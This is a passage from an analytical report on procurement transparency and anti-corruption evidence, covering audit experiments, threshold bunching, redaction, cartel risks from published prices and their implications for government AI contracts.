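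Electronic procurement seems to change who wins contracts more reliably than how many firms bid. Indian states and Indonesian provinces adopted it at different times, so researchers could compare places with and without it. Adam and colleagues and a World Bank paper on kickbacks summarize this research as finding more winners from outside the local area, better roads in India and fewer delays in Indonesia, but no increase in bids or drop in prices. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found a similar pattern after Ukraine introduced its ProZorro system. The range of winners widened, but the number of bidders did not increase on contracts that were open to competition both before and after the change. The think tank warned that the data did not allow strong claims about cause.

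### Asking firms about bribes

Contract databases don't record bribes, so the World Bank has surveyed firms about them. *Deterring Kickbacks and Encouraging Entry in Public Procurement Markets* (Knack, Biletska and Kacker, 2017) combines surveys of almost 34,000 firms in 88 developing countries with expert grades of each government's procurement system. Managers were asked what share of a contract's value "establishments like this one" typically paid to secure it, a wording meant to let them answer without admitting to bribery. Of the 5,371 firms that had sought a government contract in the past year, 1,050 said a payment was needed. Those payments averaged 11.6% of the contract's value.

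Firms reported smaller kickbacks in countries with better procurement systems. Where bidders could take complaints to an effective, independent body, kickbacks were about 2.2 percentage points lower as a share of contract value, a large difference given the average of 2.3% across all firms that had sought contracts. Kickbacks were also smaller where external audit was stronger and where officials had to justify any exception to open competition, but the quality of the written procurement laws made no detectable difference.

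The economists graded public access to procurement information separately, and this grade is the closest to a measure of disclosure. In countries with better access, firms were more likely to bid, especially small and medium-sized ones, but kickbacks were not significantly lower. The finding that "transparent" systems have less bribery thus depends mainly on the rule about justifying exceptions, which limits what officials may do as well as requiring them to disclose information.

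These features are also hard to separate from one another. Governments that publish more also tend to award more contracts through open competition, and when all four procurement grades were tested together, the link between access and bidding shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. Disclosure might still matter indirectly. A losing firm needs to know about an award before it can complain, so a regression could attribute to the complaints body alone an effect that also depended on disclosure.

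Other differences between countries could also explain the link, but the economists found that other grades of public financial management did not predict bidding or kickbacks. This is evidence against the idea that they had only measured good government in general. The link could also exist because corruption affects the quality of the system, although the economists argue that a corruption scandal would normally prompt reform, which would make good systems look worse than they are. In the median country, firms answered the survey two years before experts graded the system, so the analysis assumes that systems change slowly. The survey asked only firms that had sought a contract about kickbacks, so it missed firms that stayed away because they expected to pay.

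Knack and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 4,223 Russian firms that found the opposite result for information, with higher kickbacks in regions that were more open about procurement. In the 2019 journal version of their own study, which covers 90 countries, they say they can't rule out that such hidden influences partly explain their estimates.

### The newspaper campaign in Uganda

The best-known claim that publication cut corruption concerns school grants, not contracts. In the early 1990s Uganda's government paid local districts a grant for supplies for each primary school pupil. A World Bank survey of 250 schools found that only 12.6% of the money reached them between 1991 and 1995. Most schools got nothing, and parents and teachers hardly knew the grant existed. The government then began publishing in newspapers the amounts it sent to each district. By 2001 schools were receiving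 about 82% of their entitlement, up from 22% in 1995.

Reinikka and Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, credited the newspaper campaign with a large reduction in theft. They compared schools with and without access to newspapers, and used distance to the nearest newspaper outlet to predict how much head teachers knew. Schools with newspapers improved by about 14 percentage points more than schools without them. They had improved less before the campaign, so a long-standing advantage can't explain the gap.

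Later accounts made larger claims for the campaign. *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context* (Hubbard, 2007) quotes the economist Paul Collier's claim that "scrutiny turned 20 percent into 90 percent". But the 14-point gap is less than a quarter of the 60-point rise. The campaign's effect may still have been larger than the gap, because officials may not have known which schools were informed, and teachers may have told each other. Reinikka and Svensson once suggested that the campaign explained nearly 75% of the improvement. They later dropped the figure, and Svensson told Hubbard that they had become less comfortable with the assumptions behind it.

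Hubbard lists other changes during the same years. The government stopped sending districts a lump sum and paid each grant into a separate account, which made diversion easier to trace. It made primary education free in 1997, and enrolment almost doubled. Foreign donors made their support conditional on monitoring and on schools receiving their money, and the education ministry audited the flow of funds.

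How much corruption fell also depends on how one measures it. Officials diverted about 78% of the grant in 1995 and 18% in 2001, but the grant grew from about 8 billion shillings to 38.9 billion, so the amount diverted rose from roughly 6 billion shillings to roughly 7 billion. Hubbard calculates that, after inflation, the amount stolen fell by only 12%. If officials steal a fixed amount, the share that reaches schools rises automatically as the grant grows. If they steal a fixed share, they would have taken about 30 billion shillings in 2001 without the reforms, which prevented most of that loss. Hubbard accepts that losses would probably have risen without the new safeguards.

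Later work supports part of the original finding. Kuecken and Valfort reanalysed the data for a group that promotes rigorous evaluation. They titled one version of their paper *Fighting corruption does improve schooling* and the 2018 version *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*. The benefits may also have faded. Hubbard cites reports that public interest declined, that people could buy off complainants in very poor communities, and that some respected head teachers kept taking money, as did district officials.

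In Uganda's campaign, a head teacher could compare one published number with the money the school received. Contract disclosure usually doesn't allow such a check, because few readers of a contract notice know what the price should have been.

### When a reform changes the records

Disclosure reforms often improve the data that researchers use to judge them. For example, a database might cover 100 tenders, of which 60 draw several bids and 40 draw one. Before a reform, buyers record the number of bids for all 60 competitive tenders but for only 10 of the others, so the recorded rate of single bidding is 10 out of 70, or 14%. When the reform makes buyers fill in every record, the rate rises to 40%, even though buyers haven't changed how they buy.

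The error can also go the other way. Suppose buyers used to leave losing bidders off 20 of the competitive tenders, as Paraguayan buyers were free to do. Single bidding would then appear to fall from 60% before the reform to 40% after it. In the Paraguayan data, losing bidders were missing for around 10% of tenders, and interviewees said that reporting had improved over time. Better reporting should have made competition look stronger, so the slight decline in competition the study found may understate the real one.

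Reforms can also change who and what the records cover. Slovakia's April 2011 law lowered the value at which national procurement rules applied to construction from €120,000 to €20,000, and the number of contracts in the study's data roughly doubled. In Mexico, the dates needed to calculate how long buyers took to decide were recorded less often after the reform. The European study has a related problem because both the transparency score and the number of bids come from forms that buyers filled in. Adam and colleagues recommend supplementing the official data with surveys, interviews and documents, which don't change with the publication rules.

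### Agreement with the threshold studies

Differences in the kind of disclosure explain most of the apparent conflict with the threshold studies. The Italian and American rules publicised calls for bids to firms that might otherwise have missed them, and more firms bid. In the European comparison, the effect also came from the call for bids. The portals in Mexico and Paraguay mostly reorganised information that was already public, while the Slovak law made signed contracts public, which was too late to help anyone bid on them.

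Officials in the EU changed how they awarded contracts after the bulk release of old notices in 2015, even though those notices were already public. Similar reforms in Mexico and Paraguay had no consistent effect. The EU study used small contracts as a comparison group, whereas Adam and colleagues had no comparison group and looked at a year or less after each reform. Journalists and regulators might also need longer than that to use new data.

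Neither Bauhr and colleagues nor Adam and colleagues followed contracts after signing, when the advertised American contracts ran over budget more often. The billions in savings projected for Europe are not adjusted for such overruns.

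## Field experiments with audits and outside monitors

When a country opens a contract portal, it has often just changed its government or procurement rules too, so researchers can't tell which change mattered. In a field experiment, a lottery decides which places get the new measure. Apart from the measure itself, the groups then differ only by chance, even in ways that no database records, and these chance differences shrink as the groups get larger.

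Random assignment can also separate the effect of information from the effect of enforcement. A researcher could randomly assign towns to publish their contracts, face an audit, do both, or do neither. Comparing towns that only publish with towns that do neither would measure the effect of information. Comparing towns that do both with towns that only publish would measure what enforcement adds to publication. Real experiments come close to this design but don't follow it exactly.

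### Village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports an experiment in 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800, more than the village government usually spent in a year. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

Every village already had a disclosure rule. The team received the money in three instalments and had to explain its spending at an open village meeting before it got the next instalment. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came. Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend without a formal invitation, and the village head issued the invitations.

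In Olken's experiment, 283 villages chosen by lottery learned before building began that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project. In the other villages, the chance of an audit stayed at about 4%. The auditors would read their findings to a public meeting, where officials who had stolen money might have to give it back in front of their neighbours. Prosecutions were rare.

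A separate lottery assigned villages to different ways of running their accountability meetings. In 199 villages, Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting, so the village head could no longer fill the room with supporters. Another 202 villages got the same invitations with an anonymous comment form attached, and a member of the research team read a summary of the comments aloud at the meeting.

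To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points along every road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what the project had paid them. Because some material always blows away or sinks in, Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much an honest builder would lose. He then calculated:

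missing spending = ln(reported cost) − ln(engineers' estimate of the cost)

If a village reported spending $8,800 on a road that engineers valued at $6,900, its score would be ln(8,800 / 6,900), or about 0.24. The average score was about the same, which Olken describes as 24% of spending missing.

The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Given the overall average, roughly 28% of spending went missing in ordinary villages and 20% in audited ones. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, so most of this drop came from officials expecting an inspection, not from auditors recovering money.

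A fifth of the money still disappeared in villages that knew the auditors were coming. Olken suggests this was partly because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that could convict anyone. Officials in audited villages also gave more project jobs to their relatives, so some may have replaced one form of corruption with another.

The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the comment forms produced hundreds of comments per village, but neither measurably reduced the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce missing wages, because workers had a strong reason to check their own pay. A thin layer of gravel harmed each villager only slightly, and anyone could leave complaining to someone else. Materials made up about three-quarters of spending, so the saving on wages barely affected the total. The comment forms helped only where schools handed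 them out, because village officials tended to pass them to their friends.

The audits worked both through official power and by giving the village information it could trust. According to a later summary by Lagunes (2019), in *Guardians of Accountability*, they worked especially well where the village head planned to run for office again. Olken's experiment therefore compares publicity backed by a professional investigation with publicity that villagers had to use on their own.

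### Watchers with and without official backing

In the Mexican city of Querétaro, Paul Lagunes, a political scientist at Columbia University, tried to separate the effect of being watched from the effect of threatened punishment. There, 63% of building permit applications contained a significant irregularity, and officials rejected only 19% of those. Lagunes told the permits office that he would review 50 new applications, and he secretly followed another 50 through the city's computer network for comparison (Lagunes 2016, *Monitoring Corruption in Mexico*).

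For the first few weeks, officials treated the two sets almost identically. After eight weeks, Lagunes gave senior officials a report of specific problems, and the staff's superior told them to be more careful. Rejections then rose, and staff spent longer on each application and found more irregularities. Lagunes concluded in *Monitoring as a Democratic Imperative* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2015) that "transparency by itself proved inadequate".

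The evidence that the warning worked is weaker than the evidence on monitoring. Lagunes chose at random which applications to watch openly, but the warning reached the whole office at once, so the estimate of its effect comes from a before-and-after comparison of 100 applications in one city. The report could also have worked without any threat, by showing staff that the outsider understood what he was reading.

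Lagunes next worked with Proética, a Peruvian anti-corruption group, and the country's comptroller general, who audits public bodies. Their experiment covered small public works, such as roads, sidewalks and markets, in 200 districts. The comptroller's office first reminded every mayor that the law required them to publish project details on a public website, INFObras. Half the mayors then received four letters over 14 months. Proética named the project it was monitoring, and the comptroller's office confirmed that it was working with Proética. The third letter listed irregularities that Proética had found and, in some cases, included a satellite picture of the site.

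Districts finished their projects at similar rates with the letters (85%) and without them (87%), so the scrutiny did not slow officials down. Estimates of how much it saved vary widely.

| Draft | Comparison | Saving per project | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagunes (2017) | Median cost, unadjusted | 51.39% | No adjustment for different kinds of project |
| Both drafts | Average cost, unadjusted | 455,370 soles (about $140,000) | Significant at the 5% level |
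| Lagunes (2017) | Average cost, adjusted | 243,000 soles (about $75,000) | Significant at the 6% level, one-tailed |
| Lagunes (2019) | Average cost, adjusted | 297,900 soles (about $91,000), or 15% | Significant at the 5% level, but not in two checks |

The claim that monitoring halved costs comes from the first row, which compares the median project in each group. The two groups had different mixes of projects. Combined road and sidewalk projects made up 53% of the control group but only 35% of the monitored group, which had three times as many markets. Monitored projects also had budgets that were 709,000 soles smaller on average, a gap larger than the unadjusted saving. With about 100 projects in each group, a lottery can easily produce such differences.

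The 15% figure accounts for these differences, but it loses statistical significance when Lagunes adjusts only for the characteristics that differed between the groups, or when he leaves out one very expensive project in the control group. The 2017 draft also uses a one-tailed test, which can detect only a fall in costs. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double the p-value, to about 0.12. The Open Contracting Partnership still quotes 51.39% on its evidence page.

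It is also hard to tell from the data how any saving came about. INFObras does not break down costs for every project, and the districts fill in the figures themselves. Lagunes used satellite images to check that projects existed and visited 21 of them, but nobody dug up the roads as Olken's engineers had done. Some of the saving could therefore come from thinner concrete or more cautious reporting. It seems less likely that theft shifted to other projects, because Kamur reports in *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* that 52 unmonitored projects in the monitored districts cost about as much as the monitored ones.

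The experiment can't show what official backing added, because every monitored district received letters from both organisations. Lagunes had decided after Querétaro that monitoring alone did not work. Even the threat of punishment was limited, since Peruvian courts had taken up only a few hundred of the nearly 7,000 criminal charges brought by the comptroller. But the experiment cost at most $130,000, and its estimated savings were almost $9 million, so it would have paid for itself even if the true savings were a tenth of that.

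A third experiment, in New York City, left out the sanctions. Lagunes and a co-author audited the tax assessments of some of 211 properties and found no effect. According to *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, Taylor's (2023) review of the resulting book, they concluded that any corruption was too well contained for their methods to detect. The result could mean that monitoring fails without sanctions, but it could also mean that there was little corruption to deter.

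### Trained volunteers in Afghanistan

A trial on Afghan road projects is the main evidence that outside monitors can succeed without much help from the state. From 2011 to 2013, Integrity Watch Afghanistan, a non-governmental organisation, recruited villagers to monitor road building near their homes. According to Hivos, a Dutch development organisation, the group's volunteers usually learn to read the contract and judge the quality of the work, then press the contractor to fix what is wrong.

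Separate teams of engineers assessed the roads in 2013. Quality improved 75% more on roads where every village had monitors than on roads where none did, according to the International Growth Centre's *Community monitoring to address leakage in roads construction in Afghanistan*. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much the unmonitored roads improved. If they gained 4 points on a 100-point scale, the monitored roads gained 7, but if they gained 40, the monitored roads gained 70.

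Interviews with villagers suggested that the technical training and community organising mattered more than any formal route for complaints. The Open Contracting Partnership instead describes the trial as one in which the government opened a channel to respond to complaints, but the researchers describe a much smaller role for officials.

By 2015 the monitored roads were still good, but the unmonitored ones had caught up. The researchers think technical knowledge had spread from village to village, which would be a success for the programme. The gap might also have closed for reasons unrelated to monitoring, and the later comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

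Training may explain part of the contrast with Indonesia. Invited villagers in Java could hear a report on the gravel budget but had no way to check it, whereas the Afghan volunteers had learned what a properly built road looks like.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Since 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities by public lottery, usually 60 at a time, and audited how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends one or two weeks in each place, checking accounts and inspecting building sites. The comptroller publishes each report online and sends it to the federal audit court. By February 2015 the lottery had selected 1,949 municipalities.

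The timing was random, so some mayors' audit reports came out before an election and others after it. Ferraz and Finan used this difference in a 2008 study and found that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed corruption and rewarded those with clean reports. The effect was stronger where a local radio station could broadcast the findings. The audit had already reduced the accounts to a simple message about one mayor, and voters could act on it on election day.

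In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with those facing their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited municipalities. An audit also made later legal action against a municipality's politicians 20% more likely. The 8% reduction is much smaller than the fall of eight percentage points that Olken found, which was more than a quarter of what had been going missing.

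An audit probably convinced mayors that the risk of being audited was real. They did not know how many lotteries there would be. If they had known the odds, a past audit should not have mattered, because the next lottery treated every municipality alike. News of other audits had a similar effect. In municipalities with local media, each additional neighbour that had been audited lowered corruption by 7.5%. Radio and newspapers therefore informed mayors about the audits as well as informing voters about their own mayor.

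Avis and colleagues built a model to estimate why corruption fell. Voters may remove corrupt mayors, mayors may behave because they fear losing votes, or they may fear prosecution. Brazil's two-term limit helps separate these explanations, since second-term mayors can't run again and have no votes to lose. In the model, legal consequences account for 72% of the fall. That category includes any consequence outside elections, such as damage to a mayor's reputation, so publicity could account for part of it. The 72% also depends on the model's assumptions, unlike the 8%, which comes directly from the lottery.

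The model also predicts that raising the legal costs of corruption by 10% would reduce corruption by about 9.8%, and that raising the chance of an audit by 10% would reduce it by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors. Giving every municipality information about nearby audits would reduce corruption much less, because some mayors would learn that audits were more common than they had thought and others that they were less common.

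Avis and colleagues found that audits did not reduce irregularities caused by mismanagement rather than theft. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied appointed officials in the same programme. The only short-run gain they found was in management practices, and it lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. The two studies differ on management, but Ferrali and Kim's result suggests that the threat that restrains an elected mayor may not restrain the staff who run purchasing.

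In Puerto Rico, by contrast, politicians could predict when auditors would come. Avis and colleagues cite research there showing that audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption temporarily.

### Audits that discouraged competition

Audits can also change which procedure officials choose. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compares similar public buyers in Chile whose exposure to audits differed because their importance scores fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. This is a regression discontinuity design, not a randomized experiment, so it has the same strengths and limits as the threshold studies of publication rules.

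After an audit, buyers used fewer auctions and more direct awards. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers won more of the work. The auditors' checklist caused this shift. Auctions have many regulated steps, so auditors checked them more than twice as often as comparable direct awards and found twice as many infractions.

In a hypothetical case where each check has a 5% chance of turning up a mistake, an auction with 20 checks produces one infraction on average, while a direct award with 8 checks produces 0.4. An honest official who wants a clean record then has a reason to avoid auctions, which the audited rules were meant to encourage. Chilean procurement officers told the researchers that they saw the consequences of an infraction as severe, which would have strengthened this incentive.

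A shift toward familiar suppliers may not raise the final cost, since familiar firms ran over budget less often in American defence purchases. But it leaves fewer rival firms with a reason to look closely at the purchase. The threat of sanctions also influenced officials in Chile, who responded to what the auditors counted.

### Information with and without sanctions

The control groups in both Indonesia and Peru were subject to disclosure. Villages without an audit still had to explain their accounts in public, and about 28% of the money went missing. Peruvian districts that received no letters still had to put their projects online. These experiments therefore measure what a named reader or an auditor adds to disclosure, and they don't show how much worse the results would have been without it.

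Getting more people to use the information had little effect on average, but it worked for wages in Indonesia and for trained volunteers in Afghanistan. In both cases the readers could judge the facts themselves and had something to lose. Lagunes's 2019 review of other trials describes several in which giving citizens information about officials' performance had no effect, and one Mexican experiment in which news of corruption reduced turnout.

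Adding a credible threat produced more consistent results. The clearest evidence that the threat matters on its own comes from a Brazilian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe. In 2009 the comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points without giving the public any new records, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. Even so, official action often needed publicity to reach the people it was meant to influence.

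### From village roads to AI contracts

A village road is unusually easy to check because it has a standard design, its materials have a local price, and an engineer can dig into it to see what was used. A $200 million AI agreement may have no comparable price, and the supplier may hold much of the evidence about how well the system works. If auditors seldom found proof of theft in gravel roads, they will probably find it harder to show that an agency overpaid for a language model.

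The experiments mostly targeted officials who stole money or took bribes. With national AI contracts, the larger risks may be choosing a poor system, depending on one supplier or using AI unsafely, which look more like the mismanagement that Brazilian audits failed to reduce. Federal officials also don't have to face their neighbours at village meetings, as some officials in the experiments did. GAO can't force agencies to make changes, and they had acted on few of its AI recommendations by mid-2025.

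The Chilean result probably carries over best, because it concerns trained procurement officers choosing between legal procedures. American officials who buy AI can similarly choose between a standard contract and an "other transaction agreement," such as the military's agreement with OpenAI. If auditors examine standard contracts more closely because they involve more steps to check, officials may shift AI purchases to the other route, which leaves fewer records.

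## How disclosure rules are evaded and misused

After an audit, some Chilean buyers switched from auctions to direct awards, which auditors checked less. Researchers call it displacement when misconduct moves to a procedure or place that a rule does not cover. Buyers can also price a contract just below the value at which a rule applies, or publish a document with almost no useful information. Suppliers can misuse disclosure by using published prices to maintain a cartel.

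### The World Bank's 2003 reform

In November 2003 the World Bank tightened the rules for purchases that governments make with its loans. Buyers had to advertise tenders online and draw up procurement plans, and the Bank would review any decision to reject every bid. In *Anti-corruption in aid-funded procurement*, David-Barrett and Fazekas (2020) used about 30,000 contracts for goods and works in more than 100 countries to check whether the reform had reduced corruption risks or only moved them.

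The new rules applied only to projects approved after the change, so older projects kept buying under the old rules for years. The researchers could therefore pair contracts from the same year that followed different rules, matching them on value, sector, and the past record of the country and the buyer. The paired contracts may still come from different stages of their projects, because an old-rule contract from 2008 came late in its project and a new-rule contract probably came early.

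Single bidding fell from 22% to 18%, according to the study's abstract, while closed procedures, such as direct awards and requests for quotes from a few firms, rose from 7% to 10% of contracts. The new advertising rules hardly applied to closed procedures. The study's tables give separate single-bidding rates for open and closed procedures, so we can estimate roughly what happened to every 1,000 tenders.

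| Per 1,000 tenders | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open procedures | 927 | 904 |
| Open, with a single bid | 171 (18.5%) | 90 (10.0%) |
| Closed procedures | 73 | 96 |
| Closed, with a single bid | 49 (67.3%) | 78 (81.0%) |
| All single bids | 220 | 168 |

(The abstract gives 61% instead of 67.3% for closed procedures under the old rules.)

A study of open procedures alone would have found that the reform nearly halved single bidding. If closed procedures had not changed, the total would have fallen by 78 per 1,000, from 220 to 142. It fell by 52, so displacement cancelled about a third of the gain. The researchers' own comparison of all procedures together, which uses a differently matched sample, shows a drop of 38, which would mean displacement cancelled about half.

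Open procedures may also have improved partly because tenders likely to draw a single bid moved to closed ones. If the 23 tenders that moved would each have drawn a single bid anyway, their move alone would cut the single-bid rate in open procedures from 18.5% to 16.4% and raise it in closed procedures from 67.3% to 75%.

David-Barrett and Fazekas conclude that the net benefit "may be nil", which goes further than these numbers support. Single bidding fell overall even with the move to closed procedures included, though the confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points. Their conclusion depends on two other changes. The share of contracts signed within 14 days of the award, which they treat as a sign of careless or corrupt terms, rose from 25.0% to 29.4%, and foreign firms' share of contracts fell by two points.

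Neither change is strong evidence of corruption. GI-ACE, the research programme that funded the work, lists a signing period longer than 14 days as a warning sign, because officials may be haggling over kickbacks. Corruption could plausibly explain either a quick or a slow signing, so signing time doesn't reveal much. Foreign firms may have lost ground because online notices reached more domestic ones, and the share of contracts going to repeat winners fell from 71.8% to 65.4%. There is also no common unit for adding quick signings and single bids together.

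The researchers could not see what happened after signing, so the true displacement may be larger. Their earlier paper examined only single bidding on competitive markets and found a fall of about four points, which looked like a success until they checked the other procedures.

### Contracts priced just below a threshold

Bunching, the cluster of contracts just below a threshold, complicates threshold studies, but it can also reveal how often officials avoid a rule.

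The Czech Republic is an unusually clear case because its threshold was new. From July 2006, buyers could skip an open competition and invite five firms of their choice if they expected a construction contract to cost less than 20 million crowns (about $1 million). Lower limits applied to goods and services. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) examines how buyers responded, and *Economic Impact of Voting and Procurement Rules* (Palguta, 2016) describes the method in detail.

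Researchers sorted construction contracts into bands 250,000 crowns wide and counted the contracts in each. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold. The curve implied about 62 contracts in each of those bands, or 186 in all. The actual total was about 770, roughly four times as many.

The curve could mislead because officials like round numbers, and contracts already clustered at every million crowns. The economists therefore also compared the counts with those from before the reform. By this measure, which they prefer, the number of contracts in the last band below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 182% for services and 113% for goods. The spike stayed at 20 million crowns when construction prices changed, so it did not come from a common project size. In total, the economists estimate that officials manipulated the value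 of about 11% of the contracts that went through the new procedure.

Some of these contracts went to firms whose owners could not be traced. Czech law then allowed companies to issue shares without recording who held them, so an official could secretly own a supplier. After the reform, the chance that such a firm won a construction contract just below the threshold roughly tripled, rising by about three percentage points. Most of the contracts still went to firms with traceable owners, and the economists had no data on quality or later price changes. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found that bunching continued when the government changed the thresholds in 2012 and 2016. Tighter limits lowered final prices, except on contracts that went to politically connected firms.

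Hungary made a similar change in 2011, letting buyers invite as few as three firms for non-construction contracts under 25 million forint (about $90,000). *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2017) found a spike in the number of contracts just below the threshold and a gap just above it. Prices relative to the buyer's estimate were 9% higher for contracts just below the threshold than for those just above it, and the winning firms were 32% less productive.

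Those gaps overstate the harm, because buyers who choose to go below the threshold differ from the rest. After correcting for this, Szucs estimated that the freedom to choose bidders raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the winner's productivity by 10% to 12%. When a politically connected firm was bidding, buyers were willing to give up an extra 25 percentage points of a contract's value to get below the threshold. In his simulations, the best threshold was about a quarter to a third of the actual one. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), also finds higher prices, less productive winners and a benefit to connected firms.

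Journalists also noticed the Hungarian pattern. *Below the radar*, by the investigative news site Atlatszo, reports that contracts just below the threshold had earned well-informed suppliers almost 6 billion forint (around €20 million).

The evidence for the whole European Union is less certain. *Bunching below thresholds to manipulate public procurement* (2019) tests buyers one by one, using data on more than two million contracts. Between 10% and 13% of buyers showed a high probability of bunching, and these buyers used competitive procedures less and gave more work to local firms and repeat winners. According to the working paper, their prices for contracts below the thresholds were 18% to 28% higher, but this figure does not appear in the abstract of the 2023 journal version.

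If the test used the usual 5% significance level, it would flag about one honest buyer in 20 by chance, which could account for a good part of the 10% to 13%. It could also miss the worst offenders, because a buyer who stays below the thresholds to avoid publishing may not appear in the data.

### Bunching without corruption

Bunching of contracts just below a threshold shows that officials wanted to avoid a rule, but they may have had a good reason. In *Procurement with Manipulation* (2022), Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues studied Italian public works contracts from 2000 to 2005, when buyers could restrict competition more easily below thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000. Contracts bunched below both thresholds, but only at bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the road authority. There was no bunching at town councils and provinces, which have elected leaders.

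The manipulated contracts drew fewer bidders, but they had fewer delays and smaller cost overruns, and the winning firms were less likely to be in financial trouble. When a 2006 reform moved the thresholds, manipulation fell and results got worse. The economists think appointed officials broke the rule mainly to keep hiring firms that had done good work, while elected officials feared a scandal.

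Coviello and colleagues had data on delays and overruns, which the Czech and Hungarian studies lacked, and this may explain part of the disagreement. Institutions probably matter too, since Italian officials were monitored more closely than most. Contracts also bunch below thresholds in Sweden, and the competition authority's report *Public procurement thresholds and data in Sweden* (Konkurrensverket, 2015) treats this as a sign that thresholds distort purchases. An auditor should treat such a cluster as a reason to examine the files.

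### Publishing without informing

A buyer can also obey a publication rule while withholding most of a contract. In November 2023 NHS England, which runs the English health service, awarded a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to a group led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company. The group was to supply software that connects data held by hospitals and other health bodies. NHS England published the contract the following month with most of its nearly 600 pages blacked out.

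An outsider could learn who won the contract, its maximum value and its length. But they would need the schedule of charges to judge whether the price was fair, the performance targets to judge whether the software worked, and the exit terms to judge how hard it would be to change supplier. They can't complete any check that depends on a blacked-out page. The contract also predates the Procurement Act 2023 rules, so NHS England does not have to publish yearly performance ratings.

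In the invented example from the start, a crooked contract had a 0.675% chance of leading to action, assuming that readers recognised half of the problems they saw. If redaction cut that share to one in ten, the chance would fall to 0.135%. A government that measured only publication would notice no change, because 90% of contracts would still be published.

Some redactions are reasonable, because security details could help an attacker and a supplier may refuse to bid if rivals can read its methods. But readers cannot tell whether a blacked-out page protects patients' data or hides a bad deal. In the UK, a person who wants the missing text can request it under freedom of information law and appeal to the Information Commissioner, who can check the redactions by reading the full document in confidence. An appeal can take months, though, and by then the buyer may have spent much of the money.

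Wording can hide as much as redaction. If a buyer describes a language model as "software services", people searching for AI contracts won't find it. An agency can similarly relabel an AI system so that an inventory rule no longer applies. A buyer can also write a specification so narrow that only one company can meet it, which shuts out rivals even when the full notice is public. David-Barrett and Fazekas list this among the common ways to steer a contract.

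Timing matters for the same reason. A buyer can advertise for so few days that only a firm told in advance can prepare a bid, and GI-ACE treats fewer than 14 days as a warning sign. A losing bidder can do little with an award notice published after the buyer has signed the contract and the time for a challenge has passed. Researchers can use a late notice, but overseers need it while someone can still change the decision.

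### How published prices can help a cartel

Suppliers in a cartel agree who will win each contract and at what price. Members always have a reason to cheat, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels find it hardest to stop secret price cuts. When the government publishes the winner and the price, the other members can see whether someone broke the agreement.

Suppose, with invented figures, that three firms can each do a job for £80,000 and agree to take turns winning at £100,000. Each earns £20,000 on every third contract, an average of about £6,700 per contract. A firm that bids £99,000 when it is another's turn earns an extra £19,000. If the buyer publishes the result at once, the other two know who cheated and can start a price war that eliminates everyone's profit. Within three contracts, the cheat's lost profits exceed its £19,000 gain.

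If the buyer announces nothing, the colluding firm whose turn it was to win knows only that it lost, not which partner undercut it or whether an outsider did. A firm that cheated undetected for ten contracts could take the roughly seven meant for its partners and gain about £133,000, which would take about 20 contracts to lose again. Secrecy therefore makes cheating profitable, and the buyer benefits from the lower bids.

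In the best-known case, from 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. The economists Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard considered a building boom and a capacity shortage as explanations, but concluded that publication had made it easier for the firms to avoid competing. This is one episode in an industry with few sellers and a standard product, the conditions in which price-fixing is easiest.

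There is less evidence from procurement. Sanchez-Graells points out that the study of the EU's 2015 data release did not assess the risk of cartels. The study did find that buyers became 8.7 percentage points more likely to choose a new supplier, which suggests that cartels did not gain much overall, because new suppliers threaten them. But that figure is an average across many markets, and the effect could be the opposite in a market with three or four sellers.

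The same data can also expose collusion. The economists Kawai and Nakabayashi studied Japanese public works, where firms bid again if every first bid exceeds the buyer's secret maximum. When two first bids are almost equal, chance should largely decide which is lower, so the runner-up should often bid lower in the second round. But the lowest first-round bidder nearly always stayed lowest, as it would if the firms had agreed in advance who should win. Running this test requires the losing bids as well as the winning one.

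A government can keep most of both benefits by controlling who sees the bids and when. It could send every bid to the competition authority immediately and publish the losing bids a year or two later, when they would be less useful to a cartel for punishing a member that cheated. Sanchez-Graells takes a similar view of EU data. He wants governments to keep better records but reconsider how much of them to make public.

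### What evasion leaves in the records

Whether an outsider can spot evasion depends on the kind of evasion and on which records the buyer has to keep.

| Method | What an outsider can look for | When it stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing below a threshold | A spike in contracts just under the line | Buyers need not record smaller contracts |
| Splitting a purchase | Several small contracts with one supplier, close together | The buyer spreads the work across suppliers or departments |
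| Using a closed procedure | A rising share of direct awards | The exemption also removes the notice, as secrecy rules can |
| Redaction | The number of blacked-out pages | Always, as to whether the missing text conceals a problem |
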